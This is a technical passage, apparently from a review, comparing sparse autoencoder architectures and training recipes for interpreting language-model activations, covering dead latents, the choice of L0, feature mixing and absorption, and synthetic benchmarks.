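It also makes the gate equivalent to a threshold. Let $a$ be the shared dot product for one latent. The gate opens when $a + b_{\text{gate}} > 0$, and the magnitude pre-activation is $e^{r}a + b_{\text{mag}}$. The gate is therefore open exactly when the magnitude pre-activation exceeds

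$$\theta = b_{\text{mag}} - e^{r}\,b_{\text{gate}}$$

which is a constant for each latent. A gated encoder with shared directions is thus a JumpReLU encoder. The gated row of the table has $r=0$ and a gate bias 0.5 below the magnitude bias, which gives a threshold of 0.5.

The researchers tested gated SAEs on a one-layer model, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. Each training step uses up to 50% more compute because of the auxiliary term, so the researchers gave the ReLU SAEs 50% more latents to compensate. Gated SAEs still had the better frontier at every site, and at many sites they needed about half as many active latents for the same loss recovered. The gated SAEs' $\gamma$ was close to 1.

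Removing shrinkage explains little of this gain. The researchers took trained ReLU SAEs, froze all the directions and learned only a new scale and shift for each latent's value. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap to the gated frontier. Most of the improvement must have come from better encoder and decoder directions, in line with what Gao and colleagues found for TopK.

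The size of the gain is uncertain because ReLU SAEs tend to have many weakly active latents that raise L0 but contribute little to the reconstruction. A threshold applied after training could remove them. Gao and colleagues found that training a ReLU SAE with a weak penalty and then adding a threshold is sometimes better than training with a stronger penalty. The ReLU curves in these comparisons therefore understate what ReLU training can achieve.

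A jump could also make an autoencoder less faithful to the model it is trained on. The model's layers have no such discontinuities, so the encoder is more expressive than they are and could reconstruct activations in ways unrelated to the model's computation. *Improving Dictionary Learning* reports no sign of this on held-out text or in manual inspection, but neither check tests whether the latents play any part in that computation.

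### TopK and BatchTopK

Gao and colleagues dropped the sparsity penalty altogether. Their encoder keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations, an idea from Makhzani and Frey's *k*-sparse autoencoders of 2013:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

The main loss for a TopK autoencoder is $\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2$. It has no L1 term to cause shrinkage, and the researcher sets L0 directly. TopK also applies a threshold, but the threshold changes from token to token so that exactly $k$ latents pass.

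On GPT-2 small, with about 33,000 latents, TopK SAEs had lower reconstruction error than ReLU SAEs at the same L0 and were comparable to gated SAEs. Their advantage over ReLU SAEs grew with the number of latents. When Gao and colleagues measured the language model's loss instead, using 131,072 latents, TopK SAEs did better than both ReLU and gated SAEs.

Fixing $k$ gives every token the same number of latents, whether it opens a document or sits in the middle of a technical argument, which Gao and colleagues thought was probably suboptimal. The SAE also overfits to its training $k$, so reconstruction got worse when they raised $k$ far above that value after training. A latent that ranks just below the cut-off on a token gets no training signal from that token, so there is little reason to expect its value there to be accurate.

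Their remedy for the overfitting, Multi-TopK, adds up the losses for different numbers of active latents, for example

$$\mathcal{L}(k) + \tfrac{1}{8}\,\mathcal{L}(4k)$$

With $k=32$, training measures each input's reconstruction error twice, with 32 active latents and with 128. This was enough to make reconstruction keep improving as more latents were activated, though error at the original $k$ was slightly higher. A fixed threshold could also replace TopK after training without losing accuracy, whereas an ordinary TopK SAE loses accuracy when a fixed threshold raises its L0 above the training $k$.

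*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) lets the number of active latents vary between tokens. For a batch of $n$ tokens, BatchTopK keeps the $n \times k$ largest values in the whole batch. In the table's example, one token keeps three values and the other keeps one, for an average of two. *Priors in Time* (2025) describes both methods as constrained optimisation, in which TopK has a separate constraint and Lagrange multiplier for each input, while BatchTopK has one of each for the whole batch. The multiplier acts as a penalty for one more active latent, so this penalty varies between tokens under TopK but is the same for every token in a batch under BatchTopK.

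A token's latents should not depend on which other tokens happen to share its batch, so the researchers convert the SAE once training is over. They record the smallest value that survives in each of a number of batches, average these minima, and use the result as one threshold for every latent:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_X\big[\min\{z_{ij}(X) : z_{ij}(X) > 0\}\big]$$

Here $X$ is a batch and $z_{ij}$ is the value of latent $j$ on token $i$. In the example, the smallest value kept is 0.4. At inference, a BatchTopK SAE is therefore a JumpReLU SAE with a single global threshold.

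Bussmann and colleagues compared the designs on GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B with average L0s of 16, 32 and 64. BatchTopK generally reconstructed better than TopK and raised the model's loss less. It activated a single latent on some inputs and more than 80 on others. One cluster of inputs with very few active latents came from the start-of-text token, whose activation carries little information.

### Dead latents

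An inactive latent gets no gradient from the reconstruction error on that token. A latent that is inactive on every token can stay that way for the rest of training, and researchers call such a latent dead. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it hasn't activated for 10 million tokens.

Wide SAEs are especially prone to dead latents. Gao and colleagues cite a 34-million-latent SAE from Anthropic in which only 12 million latents were alive. In their own experiments on GPT-2 small, up to 90% of about 2 million latents died when they took no countermeasures. Dead latents waste compute and undermine comparisons at equal width, because the SAE is in effect narrower than its nominal size. If only live latents count toward width, the formula Gao and colleagues fitted to GPT-4 predicts that losing 90% of 131,072 latents at $k=32$ would raise the error from 0.42 to about 0.52.

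Early remedies for dead latents had mixed results. Bricken and colleagues used resampling, which periodically gives dead latents new weights. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that gated SAEs trained with resampling on one layer of Gemma 2 9B still had around 40% dead latents, though a modified gated loss removed the need for resampling. Researchers at Anthropic tried an extra loss term called ghost grads, which was a big improvement on one-layer models but made little difference in initial experiments on larger ones.

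Gao and colleagues combined two measures. They start each latent's encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction, and they add an auxiliary loss called AuxK. At each step, AuxK takes the main reconstruction's error, $e = x - \hat{x}$, and has the dead latents with the largest pre-activations (typically 512 of them) produce a reconstruction $\hat{e}$ of it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = \|e-\hat{e}\|_2^2$$

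This term has a weight of about 1/32 in the total loss and adds about 10% to the compute. It gives dead latents a gradient that trains them to reconstruct what the live latents miss. With both measures, only 7% of the latents in the 16-million-latent GPT-4 SAE were dead.

More recent results confirm that AuxK reduces the number of dead latents and that a low L0 increases it. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) reports on SAEs with 9,216 latents trained on text embeddings for medical search. Without AuxK, 29% of latents were dead at $k=64$, 14% at $k=128$ and 4% at $k=256$. With AuxK, the average number of dead latents at $k=64$ fell from 2,713 to 38, although the three runs varied a good deal. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on synthetic activations, BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 15 still had dead latents despite the auxiliary loss. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries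 of increasing width, had more. Many of these latents did fire, but too rarely to count as alive, which suggests that training had settled into a poor solution.

Why some models produce far more dead latents than others was unclear until recently. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with identical settings on different models and found almost no dead latents on GPT-2 but more than 70% on AlphaFold3. They trace the difference to dimensions whose average is large compared with how much they vary from token to token. A latent's dot product with the activation splits into a constant part and a varying one:

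$$w\cdot x = w\cdot\mu + w\cdot(x-\mu)$$

Here $w$ is the encoder direction and $\mu$ the mean activation. If the constant part is −5 and the varying part rarely goes beyond ±1, the latent never fires. Whether this happens depends on the latent's random initial direction. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, the ratio of the mean's size to the variation had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the initial share of latents that never made the top $k$. The SAE can recover if training adjusts its bias to subtract the mean, but this is very slow when the mean is large. Gao and colleagues initialize $b_{\text{pre}}$ to the geometric median of a sample of activations, which should remove much of the offset before training begins.

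### JumpReLU

JumpReLU gives every latent its own threshold and leaves the values above it unchanged:

$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = z\,H(z-\theta)$$

$H$ is the step function, 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. Rajamanoharan and colleagues combined it with a penalty on L0 itself, which charges $\lambda$ for each active latent regardless of its value:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\sum_i H\big(\pi_i(x)-\theta_i\big)$$

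Here $\pi_i(x)$ is the pre-activation of latent $i$. The thresholds appear only inside step functions, so the loss has zero gradient with respect to them for almost any single token. Moving a threshold from 0.50 to 0.51 changes the loss only if the token's pre-activation lies between those two numbers.

Over a large set of tokens, though, some pre-activations do lie in that gap, and on those tokens the latent switches off. The average loss therefore changes smoothly with the threshold even though the loss on each token changes in jumps. Rajamanoharan and colleagues worked out the slope:

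$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial\theta_i} = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[I_i(x)\,\big|\,\pi_i(x)=\theta_i\big]-\lambda\Big)\,p_i(\theta_i), \qquad I_i(x) = 2\theta_i\,d_i\cdot(x-\hat{x})$$

Slightly raising the threshold of latent $i$, whose decoder direction is $d_i$, switches the latent off on the tokens right at the threshold. The density $p_i(\theta_i)$ measures how common those tokens are. On each of them, the reconstruction error rises by $I_i$ on average and the penalty falls by $\lambda$. Training raises the threshold if the penalty falls by more than the error rises, and lowers it if the penalty falls by less. With a single latent, switching off an activation of $\theta$ adds $\theta^2$ to the error, so the threshold settles at $\sqrt{\lambda}$, as a fixed penalty of $\lambda$ per active latent implies.

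To estimate this slope from a batch, Rajamanoharan and colleagues substitute made-up derivatives for the missing ones during training, a technique known as a straight-through estimator:

$$\text{for } \mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(z):\; -\theta\,\delta_\varepsilon(z-\theta), \qquad \text{for } H(z-\theta):\; -\delta_\varepsilon(z-\theta)$$

Both are derivatives with respect to $\theta$. The function $\delta_\varepsilon$ equals $1/\varepsilon$ for inputs between $-\varepsilon/2$ and $\varepsilon/2$ and 0 elsewhere, so only pre-activations in a window of width $\varepsilon$ around the threshold have nonzero pseudo-derivatives. With $\theta=0.5$ and $\varepsilon=0.25$, the window runs from 0.375 to 0.625. A pre-activation of 0.4 gets pseudo-derivatives of −2 and −4, while 3.0 and 1.2 get zero. Averaging the resulting gradients over a batch estimates the true slope by kernel density estimation, a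 standard statistical method. A narrow window makes the estimate noisy because it contains few tokens, and a wide one makes it biased because it includes tokens far from the threshold.

In this recipe, the L0 penalty trains only the thresholds. The encoder and decoder weights are trained only for reconstruction, as in a TopK SAE.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues mainly compared JumpReLU, gated and TopK SAEs on Gemma 2 9B, using SAEs with about 131,000 latents on the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs at layers 9, 20 and 31. At any given L0, JumpReLU SAEs raised the model's loss less than gated SAEs did. They did at least as well as TopK SAEs trained with AuxK, and often slightly better. JumpReLU SAEs also had few dead latents without any auxiliary loss. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call the design a "mild improvement" and note that all the published comparisons come from one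 model, though preliminary runs on Pythia models looked similar.

The improvement came with a small group of latents that fire very often. JumpReLU and TopK SAEs both had more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens than gated SAEs did, except at low L0, where such latents nearly disappeared. These high-frequency latents tend to be harder to interpret. Human raters found randomly chosen latents from the three designs about equally interpretable, but high-frequency latents are so rare that a random sample would almost never include one.

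In June 2024 researchers at Anthropic concluded that busy latents, which are active much of the time, are a common result of methods that reduce shrinkage. They considered busy latents pathological at high L0 but not at low L0, where the latents overall were at least as good as those of standard SAEs. Rajamanoharan and colleagues raise the possibility that gated SAEs are already close to the best frontier attainable without busy latents. If so, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs outperform gated SAEs because of a few dozen busy latents, and the thousands of sparse latents that researchers want to interpret may be no better than those in gated SAEs.

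### How far to trust the 2024 rankings

Each of the 2024 papers reported that its own design performed best or nearly best. Gated beat ReLU in April, TopK matched or beat gated in June, and JumpReLU matched or beat TopK in July. In December, Bussmann and colleagues reported that BatchTopK beat TopK and performed about as well as JumpReLU. On GPT-2 small, BatchTopK had lower squared error than JumpReLU and raised the model's loss less. On Gemma 2 2B, it had lower squared error at every sparsity level tested, but it raised the model's loss less than JumpReLU did only at an L0 of 16.

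These rankings depend heavily on how researchers trained each design, so the activation function alone can't account for them. Gao and colleagues tested an SAE called ProLU, which ranked below the gated and TopK designs. ProLU uses the same threshold function as JumpReLU, but they trained it with an L1 penalty and a different approximate gradient. A gated SAE with shared directions also computes this function, but it performed worse than JumpReLU on Gemma 2 9B.

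Training length also matters. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained on 8 billion tokens, and Bussmann and colleagues on 1 billion. According to *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, the original JumpReLU recipe needs about 2 billion tokens, and L0 hardly falls during roughly the first billion. Bussmann and colleagues tuned the penalty until L0 was near their targets, so their JumpReLU SAEs cannot have been stuck at that early stage, but these SAEs may still have had more to gain from further training than the BatchTopK ones.

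The advantage of the newer designs over ReLU is better established, since several teams found it on different models. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reproduces it on activations from a toy model that represents 32 features in 8 dimensions. TopK had lower error than ReLU at every L0 tested, by a factor of about ten when L0 was between 9 and 13. This tenfold difference is less meaningful because, with more active latents than dimensions, both designs could in principle reconstruct the activations exactly. For both designs, the learned directions matched the true features less well as L0 rose.

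### Designs and recipes in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, according to the LessWrong post, most practitioners preferred BatchTopK to JumpReLU because it is much easier to train and is also considered state of the art. In theory, JumpReLU should perform better if different latents need different thresholds, because BatchTopK uses a single global threshold.

A recipe from Anthropic removed much of the difficulty. Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, keep the JumpReLU function but replace the L0 penalty with

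$$\lambda_S \sum_i \tanh\big(c\,z_i\,\|d_i\|_2\big)$$

With their setting of $c=4$ and a direction of length 1, the penalty is $0.38\,\lambda_S$ for a latent value of 0.1, $0.96\,\lambda_S$ for a value of 0.5, and almost exactly $\lambda_S$ for a value of 3. The penalty is therefore close to a count of active latents and barely shrinks strong ones. Unlike the count, it also has a usable gradient for weakly active latents.

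They also use the pseudo-derivatives to pass gradients to all the SAE's parameters instead of only the thresholds, and they make the window far wider. For a residual stream with 2,304 entries, the window is about 4% of the length of a typical activation, compared with 0.1% in the original recipe, so many more tokens probably contribute to each update. To prevent dead latents, they add a small penalty on latents that do not fire and set the initial biases so that about 10,000 latents are active on each input. They increase the weight of the sparsity penalty steadily from zero throughout training.

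Conerly and colleagues published no benchmarks and had not tested every choice separately, but the LessWrong post provides some evidence about this recipe. L0 responded to the penalty much as it does in an L1-trained SAE, and training no longer required a huge number of tokens. In a toy model with known features, L0 tended to settle at the true number of active features, though less reliably than with an L1 penalty. On Gemma 2 2B, these SAEs beat BatchTopK at high L0 on sparse probing, which tests how well a few latents predict a label such as a text's topic.

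Google DeepMind kept the L0 penalty and changed its form. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had already shown that a JumpReLU SAE can aim for a chosen L0 if the penalty is

$$\lambda\left(\frac{\|z\|_0}{L_0^{\text{target}}}-1\right)^2$$

where $\|z\|_0$ is the number of active latents. This removes BatchTopK's main practical advantage, and the resulting frontier was similar to that of the original penalty. Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2 on 19 December with SAEs trained on a version of this loss. McDougall and colleagues added a penalty on latents that fire too often, and an aggressive setting eliminated every latent that was active on more than 10% of tokens. They also used Matryoshka training.

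New work now usually uses JumpReLU or BatchTopK. He et al. chose JumpReLU for their Qwen3 SAEs, citing its slightly better frontier in earlier comparisons and the variable number of latents per token. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) follows the training recipe of Gao et al. almost unchanged, including AuxK with a weight of 1/32, but selects latents with BatchTopK. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ReLU, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka BatchTopK. It trains on at most 500 million tokens and uses the original narrow window for JumpReLU. By the LessWrong post's estimate, the original recipe needs more training than that, but the study also sets a target L0, which may help. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes JumpReLU and TopK in essentially their 2024 form.

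McDougall and colleagues write that they are "less excited about fundamental research into new SAE architectures" than about applying SAEs, but others are still looking for better activation functions. In *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, Yin and Townsend (2026) replace the fixed function with a trainable ratio of two polynomials, which adds 20 parameters to an existing SAE and takes about 4 to 25 minutes to train on one consumer graphics card. They prove that at the same expected L0 this design can reconstruct at least as well as ReLU and, under further assumptions, better than JumpReLU and TopK. In their experiments on three language models, it improved reconstruction at matched sparsity whether the original SAE used ReLU, JumpReLU or TopK.

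## When better reconstruction comes from the wrong features

An infinitely wide SAE that works as a lookup table would have a perfect reconstruction score and still reveal nothing about the model. Its directions would fill the activation space so densely that one would always point along the current activation. Gao and colleagues note that in this limit a TopK SAE would be optimal at its initial weights, before any training.

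No real SAE comes close to the limit. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions. If its activations pointed in every direction equally often, explaining 81% of their variance with one active latent per activation would take more than $10^{270}$ latents. The limiting case proves that a perfect score doesn't guarantee meaningful latents, but it doesn't show whether the score is also misleading at the widths and sparsity levels researchers use.

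### A correct dictionary with a higher error

An SAE can reconstruct activations better with the wrong feature directions than with the right ones, even in a case small enough to work out by hand. Suppose a model has two features with perpendicular unit directions $a$ and $b$. Feature $a$ occurs alone on 40% of tokens, $b$ alone on 20%, and both together on 40%. The SAE has two latents and no biases, and only one latent can be active at a time.

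| Activation | Probability | Error with $\{a,\ b\}$ | Error with $\{a,\ (a+b)/\sqrt{2}\}$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $a$ | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| $b$ | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| $a+b$ | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The correct dictionary rebuilds each feature exactly when it occurs alone, but has to leave one out when they occur together. The other dictionary replaces $b$ with the direction halfway between the two features. It rebuilds the combination exactly and is wrong only when $b$ occurs alone, where the closest it can get is $(a+b)/2$, which leaves an error of 0.5.

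The mixed dictionary's average error is a quarter of the correct dictionary's, but its latents are misleading. The second latent is active exactly when $b$ is present, yet its direction contains as much of $a$ as of $b$. The first latent is inactive on half of the tokens that contain $a$.

If the SAE may use both latents, the correct dictionary's error falls to 0. The mixed dictionary's error stays at 0.1, because rebuilding $b$ would mean subtracting some of $a$, and latent values can't be negative. The two curves therefore cross, and which dictionary has the lower error depends on whether the SAE may use as many latents as there are features present.

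### Too few active latents

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, found the same effect in trained SAEs. Their smallest toy model has five perpendicular features, each present on 40% of inputs, so two are present on average. One of the five, the shared feature, tends to occur with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions. When they started an SAE at the correct directions and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, it moved away from those directions, and the latents for the other four features each picked up some of the shared feature.

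When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the correlation negative, the latents included a negative amount of the fifth feature instead. They suggest that a latent for French poetry might similarly contain a negative amount of "Harry Potter", since the two rarely occur together. Such negative correlations are very common in language.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's larger toy model has 50 features in 100 dimensions, with 11 present on average, which they call the true L0. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered the features. At an L0 of 18, some latents mixed features but many were still correct, while at an L0 of 5 every latent was affected. They compared the SAE trained at an L0 of 5 with one they had built from the correct directions and held to the same L0. The trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct one. Trained SAEs also had lower errors than correct ones at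 other L0 values below 11, so a researcher relying on a sparsity–fidelity plot would reject the correct dictionary.

Setting L0 too low early in training can harm an SAE even if L0 is raised later. When training started with an L0 of 2 and raised it to 11, the SAE still had many wrong latents at the end. Starting at 20 and lowering L0 to 11 did not cause this problem.

Two theorems explain why training leaves the correct directions. The first covers two features and an SAE that may use one latent, as in the example above. If the features ever occur together, the dictionary with the lowest expected error mixes them. The second theorem covers any number of perpendicular features. It tilts the direction of latent $i$ slightly towards feature $j$, from $f_i$ to $(f_i+\varepsilon f_j)/\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}$, and works out how the expected error $\mathcal{L}$ changes:

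$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\varepsilon}\bigg|_{\varepsilon=0} = -2\,P(A)\;\mathbb{E}[m_i m_j \mid A]$$

Here $A$ is the event that latent $i$ is active and feature $j$ is present but latent $j$ is not selected, and $m_i$ and $m_j$ are the strengths of the two features. When $A$ occurs, the tilted direction supplies a little of the missing feature, and the error falls in proportion to $\varepsilon$. On all other inputs, the error rises only in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. A small enough tilt therefore always lowers the average error, so the correct dictionary is not a local minimum.

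Both proofs assume an SAE with no biases whose encoder and decoder share the same directions, and they do not fully match the experiments. The tilt in the second proof always adds a positive amount of the missing feature, but in the trained SAEs uncorrelated features did not mix and negatively correlated ones mixed with a negative sign. The decoder bias probably explains the difference, because it can supply the average contribution of the missing features, so that the latents only have to represent deviations from that average.

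The same thing happens in the two-feature example. Features $a$ and $b$ occur together on 40% of tokens, slightly less than the 48% expected by chance. If the decoder bias equals $a$, the directions $b$ and $(b-a)/\sqrt{2}$ reconstruct all three activations exactly with at most one active latent. With the correct directions, no choice of bias brings the average error below 0.13. The dictionary with the lower error now has a latent that contains a negative amount of $a$.

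### Looking for the right L0

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose estimating it from the decoder alone. If many latents have picked up some of the same feature, their directions should be more alike, so they average the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of the $h$ decoder directions $w_i$:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{h(h-1)} \sum_{i<j} |\cos(w_i, w_j)|$$

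If two latents contain amounts $\gamma_i$ and $\gamma_j$ of a shared feature and are otherwise perpendicular, their cosine similarity is $\gamma_i\gamma_j$, or 0.09 if both amounts are 0.3. Two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B have an average absolute similarity of about 0.017, so widespread mixing should stand out. In the toy model with 50 features, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0 of 11. For an SAE with only 25 latents, it was lowest near 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most common features are present on average. The right L0 therefore depends on the SAE's width as well as on the model.

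To check this on language models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. On Llama, $c_{\text{dec}}$ had a clear minimum. On layer 5 of Gemma, it was high at low L0, then nearly flat over a wide range above that. In both models, it began to rise sharply as L0 fell just below about 200, and SAEs near that value also did best on more than 100 sparse probing tasks. Most of the public SAEs they looked up had an L0 below 100, which this evidence suggests is too low.

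Gao and colleagues had found part of this pattern in 2024. On GPT-2 small, the best single latent for each of 61 classification tasks predicted the labels better as $k$ increased, then worse as $k$ increased further. Two teams have thus found that probing works best at an intermediate L0, although reconstruction keeps improving as L0 rises.

The exact value of 200 is less certain. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend $c_{\text{dec}}$ for ruling out clearly wrong values, since a nearly flat curve can't single out an optimum. The metric is useful only for comparing SAEs trained in the same way, because a dictionary of random directions would have a very low $c_{\text{dec}}$ without matching any feature.

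A single L0 may not suit every latent. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, some latents seemed cleaner at an L0 of 750 than at 200, while others seemed more mixed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that 750 was too low for some latents and too high for others. That would also explain why JumpReLU SAEs, which have a threshold for each latent, did better than BatchTopK SAEs at high L0.

### How much of a known dictionary SAEs recover

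Setting L0 correctly is not always enough to recover the true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random feature directions, with 20 features present on average. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20 to match the data. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some decoder direction was above 0.8.

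In one version of the data, all features were equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features (BatchTopK found 3), while TopK recovered 99.9% of them.

In the other version, some features were thousands of times more common than others, as happens in real text. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered only 7–9%. In every case, the recovered features were largely the most common ones. Rare features contribute little to the average error, so an SAE can miss nearly all of them with little effect on its explained variance.

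Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on the number of active features for every input, which leaves fewer other solutions for training to find. But they also call its advantage an artefact of the simplified data, partly because dictionaries held near random directions rivalled trained TopK SAEs on real activations.

The data are also unusually crowded, with many features present at once relative to the number of dimensions. Random directions in $D$ dimensions have a typical dot product of $1/\sqrt{D}$, so when $k$ features of strength 1 are present, the interference on an absent feature is about $\sqrt{k/D}$, which is 0.45 here. Even with the correct directions, a simple dot product would give about 40 absent features a higher reading than a typical present one. If Gemma 2 2B has about 200 features present per token, its interference is about 0.29, and false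 readings as strong as a real feature would be much rarer. The failure on Korznikov's data therefore shows that an SAE can explain 71% of the variance while recovering almost no features, but it is weak evidence about how many features SAEs recover from a language model.

### How closely synthetic data resemble real activations

*SynthSAEBench* is designed to make the data more realistic. Its standard model has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with 34 present on average, which gives an interference of about 0.21. Features differ in frequency, and some are correlated. Two thirds of them belong to hierarchies, where a specific feature such as "golden retriever" can be present only if a more general one such as "dog" is too. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents because language models are also assumed to have more features than SAEs have latents.

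Explained variance was a poor way to rank the designs on these data. Matryoshka SAEs had the directions closest to the true features and the best latents for detecting them, but poor reconstruction. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each contribution before choosing the next, had the best reconstruction but poor latents. When the researchers squeezed the features into fewer dimensions, the matching pursuit SAEs explained more of the variance while recovering the features less well, apparently because their more flexible encoder was using accidental overlaps between directions.

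The best SAEs reached an F1 of about 0.88 at detecting features, while supervised linear classifiers on the same activations reached 0.97. F1 combines the share of a latent's activations that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences that it catches. The classifiers' higher score shows that the activations contained information the SAEs did not fully separate.

Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on the same benchmark and got a different ranking. With 20 active latents, TopK matched the true features best (average similarity 0.64) and Matryoshka worst (0.31). The two papers measure recovery differently. Korznikov and colleagues also kept the training settings from their own experiment, while *SynthSAEBench* used settings tuned to its data, including an extra loss for Matryoshka's dead latents. The disagreement suggests that training details can change the ranking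 of designs even when the true features are known.

Korznikov and colleagues cite that rerun as further evidence that high explained variance can accompany poor recovery, and the absolute numbers support them. But explained variance was still a good guide to which SAE had found more of the dictionary. At 20 active latents, it ranked the four designs in the same order as recovery did. At 100, only JumpReLU and BatchTopK changed places, and they were almost tied.

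*SynthSAEBench* reproduces several patterns seen in language models, such as the strong latents of Matryoshka SAEs and the advantage of supervised classifiers. This is some evidence that the benchmark is realistic, although its designers knew of these patterns when they built it. They don't know how many features a language model has or how strongly the features are correlated, and they assume that every feature is a single direction. They therefore treat the benchmark as a minimum standard. They argue that an SAE design that fails when the benchmark's assumptions hold is unlikely to work on a real model.

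Board games offer a compromise between synthetic data and ordinary text. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) trained SAEs on models that had learned chess and Othello from game transcripts. The activations come from a real network, and the moves determine facts such as "there is a knight on F3". The paper tested whether individual latents picked out these facts and whether the latents together could reconstruct the board. The SAEs captured much of the board but, as in *SynthSAEBench*, less than supervised linear classifiers did. The chosen facts are still a guess at what the network represents, and they leave out whatever else it tracks, such as strategy.

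### Absorption

The many hierarchies in language cause a problem called feature absorption, which no choice of L0 prevents. Karvonen and colleagues explain it with the token "short". Suppose the model represents "starts with S" with direction $s$ and the word "short" with direction $t$, so the activation on this token is $s+t$. A correct SAE uses two latents. But "short" always starts with S, so the SAE can give its "short" latent the direction $s+t$ and leave the "starts with S" latent inactive. The reconstruction is the same, with one fewer active latent.

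The "starts with S" latent then responds to words that start with S, except "short" and any others that have their own latents. A person who looked at its strongest activations would probably label it correctly and not notice the gaps. Anyone who relied on it to detect these words would miss some for no obvious reason.

Absorption undermines the frontier as a measure of faithfulness more directly than a wrong L0 does. In the two-feature example, the correct dictionary scored better once the SAE could use enough latents. With absorption, the absorbed dictionary always scores better than the correct one because it has the same error at a lower L0. If a general feature is present on a fraction $p$ of tokens and a specific one on a fraction $q$ of those, the correct latents add $p(1+q)$ to L0 and the absorbed ones add $p$. Wider dictionaries make the problem worse because they have room for more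 specific latents.

To measure absorption, Karvonen and colleagues train a linear classifier to recognise a token's first letter from the model's activations and find the latents that best predict the same letter. They then look for tokens where the classifier is right but those latents fail. A case counts as absorption if another active latent supplies at least 40% of the activation's component along the classifier's direction. The test needs a concept that is easy to label, so it measures how often first letters are absorbed but doesn't cover other hierarchies.

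### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the training loss to discourage absorption. They named the design after Russian nesting dolls. It divides the dictionary into nested parts, and each part has to reconstruct the activation without help from later latents:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}} \|x-\hat{x}_m\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

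Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, and the last term is the auxiliary loss that discourages dead latents. For Gemma 2 2B, the sizes in $\mathcal{M}$ were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536.

Suppose the "starts with S" latent is among the first 2,048 and the "short" latent comes later. On the token "short", the smallest part of the dictionary can use only the "starts with S" latent. If $s$ and $t$ are perpendicular with length 1, its squared error is 1 when that latent is active and 2 when it isn't. Leaving the latent inactive now increases the loss, so training keeps it active, and the "short" latent only has to supply $t$.

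The inner parts have their own weakness because they are narrow dictionaries, and a narrow SAE can lower its error by mixing correlated features. For example, the "starts with S" latent could reduce the smallest part's error by including a little of the features for the most common words that start with S.

Bussmann and colleagues compared their Matryoshka SAEs with BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, using 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40. The Matryoshka SAE explained slightly less of the variance (70% versus 72%) but had a much lower absorption rate (0.05 versus 0.49). It used one latent per first letter on average, while BatchTopK spread the same information over three. At higher L0, the two designs raised the model's loss by similar amounts, even though Matryoshka's squared error was worse. Matryoshka's extra reconstructions made training about 50% slower.

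In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues found the same split between the frontier and other tests. Matryoshka SAEs did slightly worse than other designs on reconstruction at a given sparsity but best on five of the eight metrics:

- absorption;
- sparse probing, where their announcement of the results says "near best";
- RAVEL, which tests whether changing latents can alter one fact about a city, such as its country, without altering others, such as its language;
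- spurious correlation removal, which deletes the latents for, say, gender from a classifier that has confused gender with profession;
- targeted probe perturbation, which tests whether deleting the latents for one category leaves classifiers for other categories intact.

The advantage was clearest at a width of 65,000 and may shrink or disappear in smaller dictionaries. *SynthSAEBench* also describes SAEBench's metrics as too noisy to separate similar designs. The absorption result is the least surprising of the five, since the design targets absorption. The other four results are more independent evidence, but their tests all use broad concepts that people chose in advance, such as professions and topics. A design that protects general latents has an advantage on such tests, even if it doesn't represent narrower features any better.

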